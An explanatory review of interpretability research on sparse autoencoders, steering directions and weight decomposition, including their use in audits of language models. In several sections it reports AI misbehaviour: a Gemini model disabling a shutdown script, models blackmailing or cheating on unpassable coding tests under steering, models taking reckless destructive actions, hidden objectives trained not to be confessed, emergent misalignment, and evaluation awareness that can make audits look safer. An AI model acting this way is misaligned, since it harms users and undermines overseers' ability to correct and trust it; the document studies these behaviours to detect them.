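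The researchers measured how much adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods would help. For each task, they chose the standard method that did best on a validation set, then measured its performance on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing by test performance would have favoured the SAEs, because some of the many SAE probes would do well on the test data by luck.

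With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much under such easy conditions, so they also tried four harder ones:

| Condition | What they changed | Result with SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | No average gain |
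| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in eight datasets | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on the English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature never activated on the French phrase.

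Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried Bricken's method on a sample of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of them, up from 2.2 percent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 percent, which showed that much of their apparent advantage had come from using the whole prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another favourable study of SAE classifiers also used last-token baselines, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the disagreement.

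### What labels give a probe

A linear probe has an advantage when the concept is known, because training fits its direction to the labelled examples, while an SAE learns its features before anyone asks about the concept. In an invented example, each activation has the form (s + n, n). Here s is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and n measures something unrelated, such as length:

| Request | s | n | Activation |
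|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, short | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Harmful, long | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) |
| Harmless, short | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, long | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) |

The first number alone can't separate the classes, because it is higher for a long harmless request than for a short harmful one. A probe trained on labeled examples can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. An SAE could do equally well if it had one feature for harm and one for length. But if harmful requests are rare in its training data, it may have no feature for them, in which case a probe built on its other features can only approximate the right direction.

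Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that experiments like DeepMind's test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and do not really test SAEs. He thinks that even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise much better than dense ones. A DeepMind researcher replied that people need to detect harmful intent. The researcher said a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

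### Steering towards a chosen concept

The best direction for detecting a concept isn't always the best one for steering. In the example above, the harmful activations average (2.5, 1.5) and the harmless ones average (1.5, 1.5). A method called DiffMean uses the difference between these averages, (1, 0), as its direction. Adding this to the long harmless request, (3, 3), gives (4, 3), which is the long harmful request. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (4, 2), which matches none of the four requests.

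*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each of four layers came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote the labelled examples, and some test examples were near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

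For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which falls to zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The average results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
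| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples removed most of their disadvantage in detection, which suggests that Neuronpedia's labels were a large part of the problem. Features chosen this way scored 0.917, only slightly above the 0.914 of a classifier that just counted words. The better detectors were no better at steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. DiffMean steered far worse than prompting, so poor steering scores are not unique to SAEs.

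Prompting sometimes does worse than methods that change a model's activations. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026) tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. It used 70 questions, each in 32 languages, and scored whether the answer was in the right language and relevant to the question. DiffMean averaged 84.5 out of 100, and changing the activations of language-specific neurons averaged 80.1. Adding an instruction such as "Respond in German" averaged about 67, and a version of DiffMean that used SAE features scored 42.3. Prompting did worst when the target language was English, scoring 7.1, but it did much better than DiffMean for Tibetan, Georgian, Maltese and Swahili.

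The SAE version takes the difference between two languages' average feature strengths, decodes it into a direction and adds this to the original activation. The direction may poorly approximate the real difference. Gurgurov and colleagues also suspect that the SAEs' training data covered some languages badly. Public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, and the SAE version worked best at layer 25, while ordinary DiffMean worked best at layer 20. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that one complete procedure beat another in the study, but that this can't establish that the SAE features caused the difference in performance.

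### Better choices of feature

A poor label can make a good steering feature look useless. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output.

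On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, with scores of around 0.6, but less well than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags' concepts were probably easier. However, the features came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, which depends most directly on the label.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method starts from the features and keeps the ones that match a tag best. This shows that a dictionary contains some good steering features, but it may not have one for the particular concept someone needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products.

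Jørgensen and Hansen also provide evidence on whether an interpretable feature is likely to be useful. When they stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, steering became only modestly worse. Features they chose only for responding to a topic could usually also make the model write about it. They report that Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that more interpretable features tended to steer somewhat better, especially in very sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference, so its effect remains an open question.

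### Finding what nobody thought to label

All these tests start with a known concept. Peng and colleagues give the main reply in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An SAE learns its features without labels, which nobody can collect for a concept they haven't thought of. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with an ordinary probe or steering direction for a known target, and using an SAE when its reusable list of features helps with discovery or with many different questions.

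In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They removed this difference and others before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

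Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two of their datasets. In the first, which tested whether text was written by AI or a human, a successful SAE feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. In the second, which contained sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature for bad grammar did not match many of the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25 percent of cases.

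Ordinary probes could also reveal both flaws. One was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on general text, and another picked out many of the mislabelled ungrammatical sentences. But the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. This makes sense because a probe can learn the mistakes in its labels, while the feature was fixed before anyone used the labels.

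SAEs have also led to discoveries about models that researchers were not looking for. Two researchers using SAEs to study false answers came across features that were active on people and things the model had learned facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent facts or decline to answer simple questions. Lindsey and colleagues later described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

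Marks sees more promise in cases where people know the concept but can't get data that isolates it. For example, a classifier might be trained to guess people's professions from biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. No example shows whether the classifier relies on profession or gender, so a probe trained on the same data could confuse the two. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues handled such a case by having a person read the descriptions of the relevant features and switch off those that concerned gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but thinks the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists.

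### Judging methods by tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* based a general argument on the team's experience with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. In hindsight, this work taught it little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would make possible. The team learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks.

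The team now recommends that researchers choose a task with a measurable result that stands in for a real safety problem, and try the simplest methods first. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, no method, including SAEs, beat a steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They did not need to study the model's activations, because its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied when they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority.

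Results on tasks can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they are about to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team also counts a validated prediction about a model as a task result, so its standard allows research that aims at understanding.

A deeper objection is that some benefits of understanding a model may come only when that understanding is nearly complete. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to show that no deception feature takes part in a computation, but someone who has explained 90 percent of the computation still can't rule out deception in the rest. If the last few percent provide most of the benefit, tests of partial progress could make a promising approach look worthless. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, wants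 researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric, rather than compromise.

Google DeepMind's team considers the ambitious goal one bet among several, and expects most long-term progress to involve intermediate steps that researchers can test. Marks doubts that a complete understanding would be much more useful than a rough one, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should already help.

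Even if the objection is right, someone who wants a complete explanation of a model also has a reason to look for units other than those found by current SAEs. Reconstruction error matters more to them than to someone who needs a working tool, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries alone will not remove it.

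## 2025 and 2026: what these methods have found in deployed models

In an audit, investigators look for an unwanted trait in a model without knowing what it is, as one stand-in for a real safety problem. Developers have also used methods that examine a model's internals to explain misbehaviour they had already seen and to check new models before release. Some of this work used SAE features, but much of it used directions that researchers computed by contrasting sets of texts, as in DiffMean.

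### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an audit of a language model they had deliberately trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about such errors. Four teams searched the model for anything worrying without being told its objective, and three of them identified the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

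SAE features were among the tools that worked. A feature that is active on both a strange answer and the training documents behind it can link the two. However, Marks later wrote that a good baseline was semantic search, which uses an embedding model to find the training documents most similar to a query. He took this to mean mainly that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. An auditor who has the weights but not the training data can't use semantic search, but can still read the SAE features.

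Comparing tools requires more than one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool's score is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

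Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. An SAE helped little on any type of model. The SAE tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, so it could have missed a behaviour that none of those prompts triggered. The agent may also be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools that produced good evidence could fail to help, because the agent rarely used them, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A skilled person might do better with the same features.

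The results also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were the easiest to audit. For those given the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The model in the 2025 audit had also learned from invented documents, so it may have been unusually easy to audit.

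*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured how narrow finetuning changed a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text similar in format to the finetuning data. The method needs only one subtraction to find the difference and doesn't use an SAE. Models with longer and more varied training may not carry such clear traces.

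### The toxic persona

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

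To find out why, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o with ordinary pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and calculated for each feature

change = average strength after − average strength before

The researchers picked 1,000 features with large increases and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They then kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

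The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including some that are likely to give bad advice, and that training on bad advice strengthens such a character along with the rest of its behaviour.

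A persona can change a model's answers as well as its style. When Anthropic researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know the square root of 27, which it normally gives correctly. Their attribution graph connected features for young children to features for unknown answers.

The OpenAI features also corresponded to different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for satire caused factual errors. Obviously wrong advice in training tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

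#### An early warning

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad training examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 percent of the code was insecure, or when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature was much more active even when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was zero. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

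The researchers suggest that developers could use such features as an early warning. A developer would still have to decide what to do about a model that triggers the warning at 5 percent but otherwise behaves normally. In the main experiments, the feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but the researchers had ranked features by how much their activation rose in nine of those misaligned models. The model that cheated on tests is better evidence because they had not used it to choose the feature.

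Reversing the misalignment took little training and no SAE. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, the misalignment score of a model previously trained on insecure code fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misbehaviour was easier to remove than the insecure coding itself.

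Simpler methods could also control the effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues, working at the same time with smaller models, used the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers as a direction. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Some of the evidence for a persona was in plain text, since OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after training that rewarded bad answers.

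The SAE gave Wang and colleagues a list of specific hypotheses, and they report that it helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. They describe the audit as fairly easy, since they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it. As a partial check, they ranked the features again using only the training data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know what to look for could read 100 descriptions, but would then need a way to test which features mattered.

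### Eyes in prose and in code

Researchers have also used SAEs to find representations more general than a list of example texts would suggest. In October 2025, Anthropic described a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to mentions of eyes in several languages, and to eyes in faces made of typed characters or drawn in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The SVG code had no comments identifying what it drew, and a small circle activated the feature only if a larger circle for the face came earlier in the code.

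The researchers found similar features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and steered a version of the model from before it was trained as an assistant. They asked it to draw a face like one in the prompt. Subtracting a feature that promotes the word "smile" turned the smile into a frown, and subtracting it at half the strength made the mouth straight. Features that promote a word worked better for steering the drawing than features that respond to the word. These features transferred much better than the English-only "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. SAE features evidently vary a lot in how far they generalise, and readers cannot tell how far from the labels.

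### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known result on emotions in a deployed model did not come from SAE features. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and then computed directions such as

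"desperate" = average over "desperate" stories − average over all the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of other properties of the stories. The resulting directions responded to more than emotional words. For example, they responded differently when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol rather than a safe one, although only the number in the prompt changed. The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

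To test whether these directions affect the model's choices, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 percent with "hostile" added.

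#### Blackmail and cheating

They then used a version of the blackmail scenario, involving an affair, that Anthropic also gave Claude Haiku 4.5. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised such scenarios as tests too often to blackmail anyone, so they used an earlier version. They added or subtracted a direction at 5 percent of the typical length of an activation:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail rate |
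|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so it did more than disrupt the model. A lower blackmail rate did not always mean better behaviour. When steered strongly towards anger, the model revealed the affair to the whole company. This gave up its leverage and did not count as blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the emotion's pleasantness did not determine the effect.

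The same two directions affected cheating on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the researchers went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. Adding "desperate" made it check ten entries for a regular pattern and then use a formula, which would give wrong answers on lists without that pattern. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the cause of the cheating.

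A monitor for desperation would also miss some cases. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail too, and in those cases the model's reasoning was confident and had few moral reservations. Developers also can't simply turn up pleasant emotions, because adding "loving" made the model more likely to support a user's delusion that his paintings predicted the future. Subtracting "loving" made the answers harsher.

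Other researchers have found emotion features with SAEs, and these too were organised by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. When the emotions are known in advance, researchers can find this structure with fewer resources by contrasting stories, but this may blur distinctions. Anthropic tested several transcoder features for desperation in May 2026, and only one led to blackmail. An average over stories could easily combine such features.

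### Checks before release

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. The most detailed public accounts of internal methods come from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses text to examine a related problem, describing cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how graders will score it. OpenAI warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, alongside established categories such as cybersecurity.

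Anthropic has used both SAE features and directions, often in the same assessment. In February 2026, it reported that SAE features related to panic and anxiety were active in Claude Opus 4.6 when the model kept switching between two answers to one problem. It also used directions from contrasting prompts to make the model less able to recognise tests, the approach that had worked best for Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview combined SAE features and emotion directions with an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words but may make things up.

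The Mythos Preview results also complicate the findings about desperation. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, reports that steering towards pleasant emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering towards unpleasant ones made it take fewer. In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "happy" had reduced blackmail. So a developer can't assume that an emotion direction has the same effect on a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour.

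Anthropic had observed that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In June 2026, the company's analyses of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would probably not be enough to prevent them.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings seem to depend less on such findings than on how models behave. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, where models had behaved unexpectedly.

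#### Evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2

The newest card puts a number on what a model represents internally but may not write down. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts with such a score was:

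| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The result also matters for Claude Fable 5.2 because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

As cheema points out, the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but the 43 percent is much less worrying if it behaves the same either way. A judge's view that a reading is connected to a choice can't settle this, because a reading can accompany a choice without causing it. Running the same scenarios while steering the model to suppress its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with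 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would give a more direct answer, provided the steering changed nothing else.

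## 2025 and 2026: taking apart the weights instead of the activations

The SAE features and emotion directions in these audits all came from activations, which depend on the text as well as the model. If a layer only doubled every number it received, an SAE trained on its output would still find features for Arabic script, DNA and legal text, because those patterns were already in the input. Nobody could tell from these features that the layer doubles its input. Similarly, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights and got features that were easy to describe.

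This objection is central to *Paper Summary* by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that an SAE decodes the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, not the model itself. Transcoders do describe computations, but they use a different kind of network, so the computations may not be the model's own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that this mismatch makes it hard to edit a model's weights predictably or anticipate its behavior on unfamiliar text.

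Researchers have tried two ways of working with the weights directly. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a trained model into simple components. Weight-sparse training produces a new model with so few connections that a person can follow them.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector. Parameter decomposition rewrites it as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

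Each component uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies u by the dot product of the input with v and adds the result to the output, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the components don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Countless sums of this kind give the same W. To choose among them, researchers require that the model need only a few components on any given token and that its output stay the same when they remove any combination of the others, fully or partly.

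Suppose one part of a model just copies a pair of numbers. Two components are enough, one per number. To use fewer components at a time, a method might add a third that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and treat it as the only one needed for the input (0.6, 0.8). The third component gives the right output by itself, but if the other two stay in place, they add another (0.6, 0.8) and double the output. The third component therefore fails the test. SAE training includes no such test, so an SAE can add narrow features like this one, which results in feature splitting.

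The method still depends on text, because researchers can only check whether a component is needed on the texts they run. If a model always used two mechanisms together, the method would have trouble telling them apart. But the components must add up to the model's weights, except for the small Δ, and an SAE has no comparable constraint.

### From toy models to a language model

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component covered every weight in the model. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), researchers estimated how much each component mattered on an input, then ran the model with only the most important ones and trained these to reproduce the original output. Each component took up as much memory as the model itself, so the method was practical only for toy models. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 such components would require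 storing 280 billion numbers.

The stochastic version uses rank-one components. In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each component takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A second network receives the model's activations and predicts each component's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. Training tests these predictions by randomly weakening the components predicted to be unimportant. Goodfire reported that this method found the known mechanisms of toy models much more reliably. Other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a whole language model.

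Random weakening can miss a damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a deliberate search for one and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. During training, each component runs at the strength

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always runs at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength. VPD tries random values of r, and also values that an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible. The full objective is

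loss = 0.5 × worst-case error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × size of Δ

Both errors are KL divergences, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equal 0 when the two match. The importance term adds up gᵖ over all components. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the term closer to a count of the components in use. The size of Δ is the average of its squared entries.

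The frequency term discourages a component from doing two unrelated jobs, such as one when its dot product with the input is positive and another when the dot product is negative. For each component, the term adds s × log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of gᵖ over a batch of text. A component that is fully important on 8 tokens adds 25.4, while two components that are each fully important on 4 tokens add a total of 18.6, so training favours splitting the component in two.

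### Ten thousand components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, but only 9,972 were live at the end, meaning that each had an average importance above one millionth. This is fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, a comparison that later came up in the debate over neurons. The model needed 205 components per token on average. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many components, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

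In one attention block, a component of the query weights responds to forms of "to be", and a component of the key weights responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Both components span several attention heads, and computations shared between heads have been difficult for activation-based methods.

Another component responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the token "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces without any training. However, finetuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen emoticons because a few components seemed to handle only emoticons.

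The search for damaging combinations made a large difference in tracing a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Tracing without the search found six components that raised this to 0.895 when all the others were switched off. The six suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries the princess's gender forward and another detects a verb that a pronoun often follows. But when an optimiser chose the strengths of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 components, it fell only to 0.443. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does to reach it, including whatever keeps competing predictions down. Many published circuits were tested without such a search and could have the same flaw.

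VPD's own components only partly pass the test. With all of them at full strength, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones, it was 2.94, a level the original reached after 12 percent of its training. The worst-case KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of "unimportant" components still severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every search, because a strong enough one can exploit interference that normally has no effect, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

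### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. Leo Gao had also led the work on GPT-4's sparse autoencoder. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many of those numbers.

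The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact ruined the model's performance on that task.

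One complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A Python string that opens with `("` has to close with `")`, and one that opens with `('` has to close with `')`. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is almost the same positive number on every token, so the last token attends to wherever the detector is active. Here is how this works for `print("hi`, with invented numbers and a query of 6:

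| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 6 | 99.5% |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The head's output is 0.995, the average quote type weighted by attention. A positive output promotes `")`. If the string had opened with `('`, the output would have been −0.995, which promotes `')`.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task. But they chose this circuit and two others because all three looked simple, and they spent about a day of work on each.

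Another of the three circuits gives better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict a failure. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. But this circuit is much less tidy. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

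Holding the rest of the model at its average activation is a fairly weak test, as the princess example suggests. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other texts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

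### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Because a circuit in a sparse model does not explain the models that people use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing ordinary one. Before each attention and MLP block, a bridge converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and back. They also trained on mixed runs, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it, to bring the output of these runs closer to the ordinary model's.

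They tried this with two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel for the quote type and changed it from double to single. Sending this change across the bridge made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test had a smaller effect, making the ordinary model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while". The researchers picked the channels for both tests by hand. The results show that the two models share some information in a form that the bridge can translate, though the sparse model could still compute its answers differently.

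### What frontier size would take

VPD can analyse an existing model, but it needs a large second network to predict importance. Going by its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. For each token, it receives the inputs to all 24 matrices, or 27,648 numbers. The same design would receive about 1.3 million for Qwen3-8B. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to scale up with more efficient code, a better importance network and a better search for damaging combinations. They expect new problems in larger models, and they still lack a principled measure of how simple a component is.

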